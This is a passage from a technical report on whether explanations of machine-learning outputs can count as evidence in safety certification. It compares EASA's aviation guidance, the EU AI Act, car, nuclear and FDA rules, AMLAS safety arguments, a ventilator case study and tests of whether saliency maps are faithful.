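| 1B | Helps the user choose, for example by proposing a diversion airport | Enough to decide whether to follow the proposal |
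| 2A | Carries out tasks under a fixed division of work | What the system has decided or done |
| 2B | Shares a goal with the user and can renegotiate the division of work, as a virtual co-pilot might | Enough for the user to discuss and challenge a plan |
| 3A | Acts by itself, while a person can override it | Enough to judge whether to override |
| 3B | Acts by itself with no end user | Nothing, as there is no end user |

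The same runway detector could belong to different levels depending on its use. If it only drew a box on a display, it would resemble EASA's example of Level 1A, a system that helps the crew see other traffic. The pilot would then need no new kind of explanation. If it advised the pilot to go around, it would be at Level 1B and would have to support that advice. If it also flew the manoeuvre under the pilot's supervision, it would be at Level 2.

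EASA reasons that AI at Level 1A changes neither the user's work nor how the user interacts with the equipment. This is reasonable for a display's layout but less convincing for its errors, because a learned detector can fail in conditions that look ordinary to a pilot, and a pilot used to older instruments may not expect that.

End users no longer need explanations at Level 3B, where the system has the most authority. EASA expects engineers, certifiers and investigators to need them at every level, with the amount depending mainly on how much harm a failure could cause. Explanations for a fully autonomous aircraft therefore have to come entirely from evidence prepared before the flight and records kept during it.

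For now, EASA also limits how critical a learned component can be. It accepts supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, only below the two highest assurance levels. It restricts unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, to components at a level equivalent to Level D. EASA set these limits because it has little operating experience with its guidance and still lacks means of compliance for some demanding objectives. No explanation would currently get a neural network approved at the level reserved for catastrophic failures. EASA also separately addresses the risks that remain because nobody can fully explain how a model works.

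### EXP-17: validity without a means of compliance

EASA proposes five attributes for assessing an explanation to an end user: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction (its term for the amount of detail), timeliness and validity. It provides an anticipated means of compliance for every attribute except validity. Under EXP-17, the applicant should ensure that the explanation of each relevant output is valid.

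Several other objectives lack a means of compliance, including EXP-04 on confidence and EXP-05 on monitoring inputs. The gap matters less for those objectives because they indicate what to measure. An engineer can compare reported confidence with actual accuracy, or send the monitor an out-of-range input. EXP-17 doesn't identify anything to measure or specify what an explanation has to match to be valid.

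An explanation could be valid in at least two senses. It could be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the network responded to, or it could give a good reason to believe the output. Suppose the runway detector draws its box around a road, and the explanation given is that it detected painted stripes. If the network did respond to the stripes, the explanation is faithful, but the stripes are still a bad reason to believe that the road is a runway. An engineer looking for the cause of the error needs a faithful explanation, while a pilot deciding whether to land needs to know whether the reason is a good one. An applicant could satisfy EXP-17 in one sense and fail it in the other.

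EASA had reasons not to prescribe a test for explanations. It described explainability methods as a key area of current research, and prescribing a poor test may do more harm than waiting for a better one. Applicants can also propose their own test and discuss it with EASA during certification.

Still, the omission biases the assessment towards explanations that users like. A company can show that an explanation is clear, suitably detailed and timely by having pilots try it in a simulator, but an unfaithful explanation could also do well on all three. Relevance is a partial safeguard, because a pilot who relies on a false explanation should sometimes misjudge the output. However, a simulator study would reveal this only if it included cases where the system is wrong, and EASA's guidance on EXP-12 doesn't call for such cases.

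### EXP-13: explanation as a way to build trust

The guidance on EXP-13 lists the user's general trust in the system among the factors that determine how much detail to provide. EASA observes that a user who trusts the system might accept a shorter explanation, while one with little trust might ask for more information to build trust and accept the system's decision.

This is a poor basis for deciding how much to explain because it leaves out whether the system deserves the trust, though it may well describe how people behave. In a hypothetical example, a runway detector places its box correctly on 70 of 100 snowy approaches. A pilot who accepts every box accepts 30 wrong ones, which is over-reliance, while a pilot who rejects every box rejects 70 correct ones, which is under-reliance.

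If designers followed the guidance, the trusting pilot would get a shorter explanation, even though that pilot is the one approaching the wrong place. The sceptical pilot would get more detail. If that detail only persuades, the sceptic will begin to accept all 100 boxes, which avoids 70 needless go-arounds but leads to 30 approaches to the wrong place. To help both pilots, an explanation has to distinguish the 70 correct boxes from the 30 wrong ones.

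EASA accepts that explanations need not always increase trust. It notes elsewhere in Issue 2 that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not make the user trust the system more, and EXP-12 and EXP-19 both give the user grounds for rejecting an output. But a designer who reads only EXP-13 could reasonably conclude that a user's reluctance is a problem that explanations should solve.

More recent EASA documents put more weight on the opposite danger, over-reliance. In a November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller noted that the agency was moving over-reliance from its ethics objectives to its human-factors guidance. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) warned that operators may over-trust or under-trust the system's outputs, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

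### The drafts that follow Issue 2

Two later documents may change these objectives. The first is proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, which EASA (2026) released on 3 June, accepting comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from stated knowledge. It also covers Level 3 systems, which Issue 2 left for later. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post on the draft's opening chapters, reports that the draft still separates explanations for developers from explanations for end users.

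The second document, EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, is the first step toward binding regulation. EASA published it on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. It proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI across aviation, covering systems that assist people or work with them but not Level 3 systems. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second notice will connect the general specifications to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

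EASA's own accounts of the proposed rules describe the purpose of explanation differently from the guidance on EXP-13. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency presents operational explainability as a way to ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes the agency's aim of systems that are "technically reliable and operationally understandable". Explaining a system's limitations will sometimes rightly reduce a user's trust in it.

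For the validity objective, neither EASA's announcements of the two drafts nor its conference paper describes a way to check that an explanation is valid. The paper says only that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. Because the two drafts are not final, EASA can still reword EXP-13 and EXP-17 or add the missing means of compliance. Applicants who have planned around Issue 2 should compare both objectives with the drafts, and again with the final texts.

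The conference paper contains a principle that could help, on AI-based tools that approved organisations use. EASA thinks a tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently check its output. If they rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The same reasoning would suit software that produces explanations. A saliency map would need little scrutiny if it only gives an engineer an idea to test, but much more if a safety case cites it as evidence.

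A means of compliance may also come from industry. EASA has said it will draw on the work of a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE, which write technical standards for aviation. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes EUROCAE's ED-324 as the first dedicated aviation standard for AI. In June 2026, the paper listed it as still in development, with a target date of December 2026.

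The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants rules stricter than EASA's objectives. It told Halldale that black-box systems, whose processing people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation. It also argued that the label "AI" does not justify less control or understanding. EASA's objectives allow an applicant to use a deep neural network if the surrounding evidence is good enough and the function is not too critical.

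### Requirements outside aviation

Other regulators and standards bodies have been less specific. The table compares five documents that bear on power grids, cars, hospitals and nuclear plants.

| Document | Status | Who must understand what | Test of fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Law, with high-risk duties postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Organisations that use the system must be able to interpret its output, and the people overseeing it must understand its capacities and limitations | None specified |
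| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification for road vehicles, 2024 | Developers and assessors must understand why the AI is safe enough for its function | None prescribed |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Voluntary technical specification for AI in general, 2025 | Different groups need different things, which developers should identify | No pass mark |
| Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators' paper | Non-binding principles, 2024 | Developers and plant staff need to understand the AI's role and how it can fail | None specified |
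| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on clinical decision support | Guidance on a legal exemption, revised in January 2026 | Clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation for themselves | None, as exempt software gets no FDA review |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes its strictest technical duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions that state, among other things, how accurate the system is and when it may become dangerous. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". A developer whose system doesn't explain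 individual outputs can therefore argue that this requirement does not apply.

Article 14 of the Act requires the people who oversee the system to be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act is clearer on this point than the guidance on EXP-13, because it treats excessive trust as a danger from the start.

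Suppose a grid operator uses a neural network to decide when to disconnect an overloaded power line, and the control room sees a chart of the factors behind each decision. If the chart is unfaithful, the staff can't interpret the output correctly, so a regulator could argue that the system breaches Article 14. But the Act sets no procedure for checking whether the chart is faithful. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy from the system but not from its explanations. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill in the details of the Act, and these could in principle include a test of fidelity.

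The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Commission proposed amending the Act in 2025 to reduce regulatory burdens. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists by name, such as power supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

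For aircraft and cars, the Act instead works mainly through existing safety laws, which legislators must align with its requirements when they write new rules on AI. In aviation, this process produced EASA's proposed rules, so Articles 13 and 14 will reach pilots through EASA's objectives on explainability and human factors.

### Standards for cars and for AI in general

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in road vehicles and supplements ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement among its members. Compliance is voluntary, although carmakers often require their suppliers to comply with safety standards.

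ISO/PAS 8800 covers the work from setting safety requirements for the AI, through selecting data and testing the model, to arguing that the result is safe enough. Explainability is one of the properties that may matter, depending on the function and the hazards, so a developer has to say what an explanation contributes before choosing a method. Explanations of an emergency brake's decisions, for example, would be for the engineers who investigate false alarms. The specification does not prescribe a test that such explanations must pass, and researchers have since derived their own criteria from it.

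ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 is specifically about explainability and applies to any industry. It describes what different groups want from explanations and which methods might provide them. It also classifies explanation methods by their properties and gives guidance for the stages of a system's life up to re-evaluation and retirement, according to a contents list that DIN, the German standards body, has put online. The guidance on stages is useful because explanations, like test hours, go out of date when engineers retrain a model.

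As a catalogue, TS 6254 helps an engineer who knows what question to ask and needs a method to answer it. It can also give people in different companies a common vocabulary. It sets no minimum level of fidelity for explanations, so a supplier can follow it without showing that any explanation is true.

### Nuclear power

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in September 2024. The paper offers principles for developers and operators but does not change the three countries' legal requirements.

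The regulators start from established nuclear safety engineering and consider what AI adds to it. In their view, an application needs more care when a failure would have more serious consequences or when the AI is more autonomous, much as in EASA's assurance levels and levels of automation. An AI tool that sorts maintenance reports for an engineer to read would rank low on both scales, while one that adjusted coolant flow by itself would rank high.

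The paper treats explanation as one part of designing a system in which people and AI can each do their share of the work safely. Plant staff need to know what the AI is for, what its limits are and when to take over. The paper leaves it to developers to show that a particular explanation gives staff this knowledge, and it sets no test for whether the explanation is faithful.

### Clinical decision support in the United States

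In the cases above, an explanation is something that a regulated system should have. Under US medical law it can help to decide whether the FDA regulates the software at all. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as heart monitors.
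2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

The fourth criterion makes explanation a condition of the exemption. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, the inputs it needs, its logic or method, the data they relied on, and the results of any clinical validation. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected patient data. Much of this information concerns decisions the developers made. A doctor can use it to check whether the developers tested the software on patients like the one being treated, which attribution scores would not show.

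Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic because a laboratory identified a certain bacterium and a published guideline names the drug for it. A doctor can look up both facts and reach the same conclusion without the program. If a neural network recommends the drug because of a pattern in 200 items of the patient's record, the doctor can read about the training data and the validation study but can't trace how the network got from this patient to this drug. A chart of the five most important items would make the recommendation look easier to review, but unless the chart accurately reflects what the network relied on, the doctor wouldn't be reviewing the actual basis for the recommendation.

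The FDA and EASA also treat urgent decisions differently. The FDA considers that a clinician facing an urgent decision may not have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so software for such decisions is likely to still be regulated as a device. EASA allows explanations in urgent situations to come afterwards, which it can do because the system is subject to certification either way.

Until it revised its guidance in January 2026, the FDA expected exempt software to offer a clinician several options. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A clinician with no alternatives to compare depends more on being able to check the basis for the recommendation.

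The exemption gives developers an incentive to provide explanations, but also to make them look better than they are. A developer who concludes that the software meets all four criteria can put it on the market without submitting it to the FDA. If its explanations are plausible but unfaithful, they may help the software avoid official review and also reassure the doctor who is supposed to carry out the review instead. Software that fails the fourth criterion is treated as a medical device rather than banned, and the FDA can ask for evidence that it works.

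## Where can an explanation serve as evidence in a safety case?

In a safety case, every item of evidence has to support a particular claim. A saliency map for a runway detector might support the claim that the detector does not rely on the approach lights, but it can't show that the detector is safe. A reviewer can ask how strongly the map supports the claim about the lights and whether the safety of the aircraft depends on that claim.

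### The parts of a safety argument

A safety argument starts with a broad claim, for example that a component meets its safety requirements in a stated environment. Engineers divide this claim into sub-claims until each one is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. Many draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard graphical language that Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Rectangles contain claims and circles point to evidence. Other shapes record the reasoning that connects a claim to its sub-claims, the context in which the claim holds, and the assumptions behind it. A diamond marks a claim that still needs support.

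For the runway detector, one branch might contain the claim that the detector finds runways in glare, supported by test results on wet-weather images. Another might contain the claim that the detector does not rely on the approach lights. Attribution scores could support the second claim, as could a test in which engineers erase the lights from the images and count the runways the detector still finds. If the attribution method later proves unfaithful, engineers can use the tree to see which claim has lost support and whether other evidence for it remains.

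### The six stages of AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to help developers build such arguments for learned components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a template argument for each stage of the process, with blanks for the developer to fill in. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, reports that the whole process yields 34 documents, datasets and other items.

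Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs.

1. **Scoping.** Engineers work out what the car's safety requires of the detector. It must find a stop sign in 95% of video frames once the car is within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
2. **Requirements.** They translate this into something they can measure on a model. Here it is a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which has to hold across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, obstruction and damage to the sign.
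3. **Data.** They specify what data would be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Model learning.** They train the model and record why they chose it.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the model against every requirement, using data that the developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model and test the whole system. They also list the errors they expect in an "erroneous behaviour log" and show that the system can tolerate them.

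AMLAS always requires developers to set requirements for performance and robustness (here, good performance on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data). Interpretability is optional. Hawkins and colleagues accept it as a safety requirement only if developers can link it clearly to a safety outcome, and their template leaves developers to fill in that part of the argument. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) describes a template by Ward and Habli for this part, which starts by asking why the project needs interpretability. This is a sensible first step, because without a reason for needing interpretability, the safety case has no claim for an explanation to support.

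Hawkins and colleagues suggest verifying interpretability by asking experts to evaluate explanations. Their example is a system that produces a map of the retina as an intermediate step in diagnosing eye disease. Verifiers could show clinicians the map without the diagnosis to check that the clinicians can interpret it. Verifiers would need a different test to show that the diagnosis follows from the map.

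### A safety argument for weaning patients from ventilators

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) built a partial safety argument that uses explanations as evidence. Their system helps doctors decide when to take an intensive-care patient off a ventilator. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long prolongs the patient's risk of pneumonia and other complications. The safety requirement is therefore that the system's prediction of readiness is timely.

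The team trained a convolutional neural network on hospital records to predict from 25 features whether a patient will be ready within the next hour. The argument has a branch for each stage of development.

| Claim | Evidence | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The data is complete, accurate, balanced and relevant | None presented | Undeveloped |
| The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability | Test scores of six kinds of model | Supported |
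| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influential training patients | Partly supported |
| The software is correct and reliable | None presented | Undeveloped |
| The model performs well | Test scores | Supported |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Needs more patients |
| Predictions rest on valid clinical factors | Attribution scores, medical literature and clinicians' opinions | Supported |

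**Choosing the model.** The team scored each model by how often it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The network scored 0.923, logistic regression 0.827, a decision tree 0.808 and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, 0.748. The network therefore misorders about 8% of pairs, compared with 17% for logistic regression, the better of the two readable models. That is a strong reason to accept an opaque model, although the comparison didn't include the additive models that Rudin recommends. Random forests usually beat a single tree, so a reviewer might ask how carefully the team tuned the alternatives.

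**Choosing the training patients.** Some patients in the records needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours of its removal, and the team suspected that these cases would teach the network to recommend removal too early. They trained one network with these patients and one without. Overall accuracy differed only slightly, so they examined one test patient on whom the networks disagreed. The network trained without the suspect cases correctly predicted that this patient should stay on the ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off it.

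To find out which training patients had led the second network astray, the team used influence functions. These estimate how the error on a test patient would change if a training patient counted slightly more:

influence(*z*, *z*_test) = −∇*L*(*z*_test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *L* is the model's error on one patient, and ∇*L* is the direction in which changing the weights increases that error fastest. *H* describes how the average error curves as the weights change. A positive result means that counting training patient *z* more heavily would worsen the prediction for the test patient. With the formula, the team doesn't have to retrain the network once for every patient they might remove.

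Three of the fifteen most harmful training patients were failed cases. Among the most influential failed cases, more were harmful than helpful, and the team left this group out of the final model. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because it concerns a single test patient and because three out of fifteen is a high share only if failed cases make up much less than a fifth of the training data. A stronger test would compare the two networks on many patients who later needed the tube again, since a premature recommendation would harm them most.

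To check which clinical factors the model relied on, the team used DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. Averaged over the dataset, the five most important features were the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen concentration, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero. Clinicians found this reasonable, and several of the top features also appear in a published checklist for weaning patients off ventilators.

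These scores support the claim that the network uses sensible factors only if they are faithful to the network's computation, and agreement with clinicians shows only that they are plausible. The reference input also combines the lowest value of every feature in the data, which is unlikely to describe any real patient, and a different reference could give a different ranking.

The ranking also raises a question about the top claim, because doctors set the ventilator's mode themselves and may change it when they begin to wean a patient. A network that relies on the mode may partly be detecting a decision that doctors have already made, in which case its advice would come too late to be useful. The attribution scores can't establish whether this is happening, but an assessor can use them to decide what to investigate.

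Jia and colleagues used counterfactual explanations to check the network's robustness. For one 78-year-old woman, the network gave a score of 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. The team used software called DiCE to generate three counterfactual explanations, which lowered the score to 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. Each changed at least five of the 25 features. They take this as a sign of robustness, because a small error in one measurement would not reverse the prediction.

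The counterfactuals show that five changes are enough to flip the prediction, but fewer might also be enough. All three counterfactuals include a lower setting for one airway pressure, a successful breathing trial and a different ventilator mode. An engineer could test whether those three changes alone flip the prediction. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient can't establish robustness, and they mark this branch as incomplete.

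### Why Jia and colleagues do not think explanations are enough

Explanations can't fill some of the gaps in the argument. They can't show that the software runs correctly, which requires established techniques such as code analysis and test coverage. They also can't replace clinical trials, which Jia and colleagues expect regulators will often require before hospitals use such a system.

Attribution scores also describe the model without justifying it, so a clinician still has to judge whether sedation should affect the network's output as much as it does. Jia and colleagues consider this normal and do not expect software to make that judgement. They are more concerned that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate explanation methods. They cite two evaluations of the same simple saliency method with different conclusions, so a developer could defend or reject the method by choosing which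 evaluation to quote.

Retraining the network also means generating the explanations again and reviewing every claim that depends on them.

### Nineteen criteria for six methods

Jia and colleagues chose their explanation methods by judging what each claim needed. Priyadershi and colleagues tried to derive the choice from safety documents. They took the AMLAS guidance and three car-safety documents, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, and extracted 19 criteria covering seven stages of a system's life. Four of the criteria concern hazard identification, where the output of an explanation method should contain:

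- a directed chain from an input condition to hazardous behaviour (H1)
- the size of the effect (H2)
- a way to control for confounding, where a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the effect (H3)
- a list of triggering conditions (H4)

They then scored six methods: SHAP, saliency maps, counterfactual explanations, a driving model's own written reasoning, structural causal models, and causal tracing. A structural causal model is a graph with arrows from causes to effects and equations for their strength. A method earns 2 points for a criterion if its type of output contains what the criterion requires, 1 if it partly does, and 0 if it cannot. On H1, the structural causal model earns 2 because its graph has arrows. A counterfactual earns 1 because it implies one path at a time, and SHAP earns 0 because its output is a ranked list, which has no arrows.

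For each stage, they compare the best causal method with the best of the others:

gap = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / (2 × number of criteria)

Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum score is 8. The structural causal model scores 8, and the next-best method, counterfactual explanations, scores 3. The gap is (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5%. Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary wherever the gap is at least 30%. This rule makes them necessary for hazard identification, and for data management and incident investigation, where the gap is 50%. At the other four stages, some non-causal method does at least as well as the causal ones.

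The structural causal model scores 35 of 38 points across all 19 criteria, followed by causal tracing with 25, counterfactuals with 17, written reasoning with 15, SHAP with 14 and saliency maps with 7.

Changing any single score by one point would not alter any of the three verdicts, but a change in interpretation that affects several scores at once could. Losing three points would reduce the gap for hazard identification to 25%, which is below the threshold. Losing two points would bring the gap below the threshold at either of the other two stages.

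### What the standards mean by "cause"

Such a change in interpretation is plausible. Where a standard asks for causes and effects, Priyadershi and colleagues assume it means causes in Pearl's sense, so the evidence must show what would happen under an intervention. They acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. They also inferred H2 and H3 from the standards rather than taking them directly from the text.

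Safety engineers have long used "cause" more loosely, to mean a well-reasoned account of how a fault leads to harm. An engineer can use test results, incident reports and knowledge of the design to draw a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine to produce a hazard. The ISO/PAS 8800 clauses that Priyadershi and colleagues cite for H1 require a safety analysis to identify faults, insufficiencies and errors, but they do not require one explanation method to produce the whole causal chain. An engineer could therefore use SHAP to find a suspicious feature, test it with an experiment and write the chain by hand. The scoring rule gives no credit for such combinations, although a safety case normally consists of them.

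The scoring also treats each method as having one fixed type of output. SHAP earns few points because Priyadershi and colleagues consider it a measure of association. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows that whether it is one depends on how the software fills in the inputs it leaves out. Suppose a model has two inputs that are always equal in the data, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs the first. If the software fills in a missing input with a value that fits the known one, the second input gets a score of ¼ when both are 1, even though the model doesn't use it. If the software draws the missing input independently of the known one, the second input correctly gets zero. Janzing and colleagues prove that the second calculation gives the effect of an intervention on the model's inputs.

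*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a causal graph of the real world to the Shapley calculation, which separates a feature's direct effect from its effect through other features. The method still produces a list of scores, so it would fail H1, and somebody has to supply a correct graph. But it might do better than ordinary SHAP on H2 and H3.

All four researchers work for NVIDIA, which supplies driving software, and they scored the methods themselves. The verdicts in favour of causal methods don't obviously help the company, and the researchers report failures of their own causal graph. The conflict of interest is more direct for written reasoning, which NVIDIA's driving model produces. That method ties for first at runtime monitoring and scores highest at model development. Priyadershi and colleagues plan to have two or three outside raters repeat the scoring and promise to downgrade any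 verdict the raters contest.

### The right type of output with the wrong content

Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that a method can earn full marks under this scheme and still give wrong answers. In their pilot study, for example, the causal graph missed four of the seven kinds of disturbance. They fitted the graph to ten different selections of the 1,996 driving clips, each of which had one clean version and 39 disturbed ones. A looser statistical setting added fog to the graph, but rain, motion blur and blocked sensors never appeared. The team attributes their absence to smaller effects and sparse data that its statistical test could not handle.

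The method gets full marks on H4, the list of triggering conditions, even though this particular list is incomplete. The omission could be dangerous in a safety case, because an engineer who took a missing arrow to mean "no effect" might leave rain out of the hazard analysis, and the diagram would appear to justify that decision.

The plain comparison of clean and disturbed clips, which detected all seven effects, is a controlled experiment. The experimenters added the disturbances themselves and kept everything else in each clip the same, so no third factor can explain the difference. The comparison therefore measures the effect of an intervention in the sense that Pearl requires. Priyadershi and colleagues undersell it by classing it as correlational and recommending it only for screening.

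In a companion study, *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) measured the average distance between the path an NVIDIA model planned and the path the car took. It was 2.00 metres with clean images, 2.09 in simulated heavy fog and 2.30 with the strongest image noise. With 1,996 clips, neither increase is likely to be due to chance. Such an experiment can therefore give the size of each effect, as H2 requires, without a causal graph.

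The experiment doesn't show the steps by which fog changed the path, and it covers only the disturbances that somebody thought to simulate. Even so, the pilot supports a different conclusion from the one its designers emphasise: hazard identification needs causal evidence, but engineers can often get it more reliably by experimenting on the system than by fitting a causal graph to data.

The pilot is also a weak test of SHAP. The SHAP scores explained a separate model that the team trained to predict how far the path would shift, and that model accounted for only about 12% of the variation in new clips. SHAP ranked the true cause of one large shift eighth, but that error may have come from the model rather than from SHAP.

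### What an accident investigator needs

A certifier has to judge a runway detector as a whole, whereas an investigator starts with one wrong output. Priyadershi and colleagues say the investigator's evidence should locate the fault, distinguish root cause from symptom, show whether anyone already knew about the trigger, and support updating the safety case.

Suppose an aircraft gets no runway guidance on a wet evening and lands badly. The camera, the network, the confirmation rule or the display could be at fault. An investigator can check each in turn using the kind of recordings that EASA wants aircraft to keep. If the confirmation rule received no detections, the fault came earlier in the system. The investigator can then rerun the network on the recorded images with the glare edited out. If the network now finds the runway, glare is probably the cause, though the investigator should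 check that the editing did not change anything else relevant.

The investigator next checks the erroneous behaviour log that AMLAS requires. If the developers predicted that glare would cause misses, the planned response failed, and the investigator has to find out why. If they did not, the hazard analysis has a gap, and other aircraft with the same software may be at risk. Either way, someone has to trace the failure up through the safety argument. For instance, if the argument assumed that misses in successive images were independent, every claim that depends on that assumption is unsupported until the developers repair the argument.

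The pilot study suggests that finding the root cause will be the hard part. When Priyadershi and colleagues tried to identify the disturbance from its downstream effects, they were right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% they would have achieved by always guessing the most common disturbance. Their causal graph had a label identifying the disturbance the experimenters had applied, which an investigator working from an aircraft's recorded data would not have.

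## How can an engineer tell whether an explanation is faithful?

The clinicians who found the ventilator network's attribution scores reasonable could not check whether the scores described the network correctly. Before citing an explanation as evidence, an engineer has to test the method that produced it, just as a laboratory calibrates an instrument before relying on its readings.

### Why experts can't judge faithfulness by eye

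*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often confuse faithful explanations with plausible ones, and that human judges can assess only plausibility. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation described a model correctly would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Judges without that understanding can only compare the explanation with how they would do the task themselves. For example, if ten pilots approve a saliency map that highlights a runway's painted stripes, they have confirmed only that stripes are a good way to recognise a runway.

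An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose display highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would accept more right answers and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Such a display could be a useful warning, but it would mislead an engineer looking for the cause of an error.

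Some automatic scores have the same weakness. Researchers often rate a saliency map by how much of it falls inside an outline that a person has drawn around the object. If a network relies on the grass beside the runway, a faithful map should highlight the grass, but the outline score would penalise it for doing so. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses such scores and finds no consistent benefit from larger models. Because of this weakness, the study also includes separate tests of fidelity.

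Jacovi and Goldberg also want engineers to test models that developers describe as inherently interpretable. Their example is attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to a later step in many language models. Researchers treated these weights as explanations because they are part of the computation, until several studies cast doubt on whether they show what drives the output. A short rule list is safer in this respect because a reader can follow the whole computation.

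### Randomising the network

An engineer can test whether an explanation is faithful without human judges by finding a situation in which a faithful explanation would have to change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues created such a situation by erasing what a network had learned.

In "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018), Adebayo and colleagues computed a saliency map for an image, replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, and computed the map again. If the map stays the same, it can't reflect anything the network learned. They randomised the layers one after another, from the output back to the input, and compared the maps partly by rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

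A second test uses a network trained on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of those labels. This network does no better than guessing on new images. A map that looks the same for this network and for one trained on the true labels can't explain how images relate to their correct labels.

Two methods, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, passed. The plain gradient measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes very slightly, and Grad-CAM marks broad regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values during the calculation, failed the weight test. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no neural network.

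With integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised many layers. But someone who looked only at the picture would have missed that the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as randomisation began.

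The result of a randomisation test can depend on how engineers measure the change in the explanation. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a small medical-image network that produces its own importance map. After randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963 out of 1, which looks like a failure. But the maps shared only 10.9% of their most important tenth of image patches, close to the 10% expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values tend to have high cosine similarity whatever they highlight.

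*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which examines models of the Earth's weather and climate, uses a better baseline. It randomises each model with five different seeds and compares the resulting explanation maps with each other and with the trained model's map. The similarity between two random models' maps shows how much of a map comes from the input and the network's structure alone. In a hurricane forecast, the trained model's map always resembled the random models' maps less than those maps resembled each other, so training had changed the explanation.

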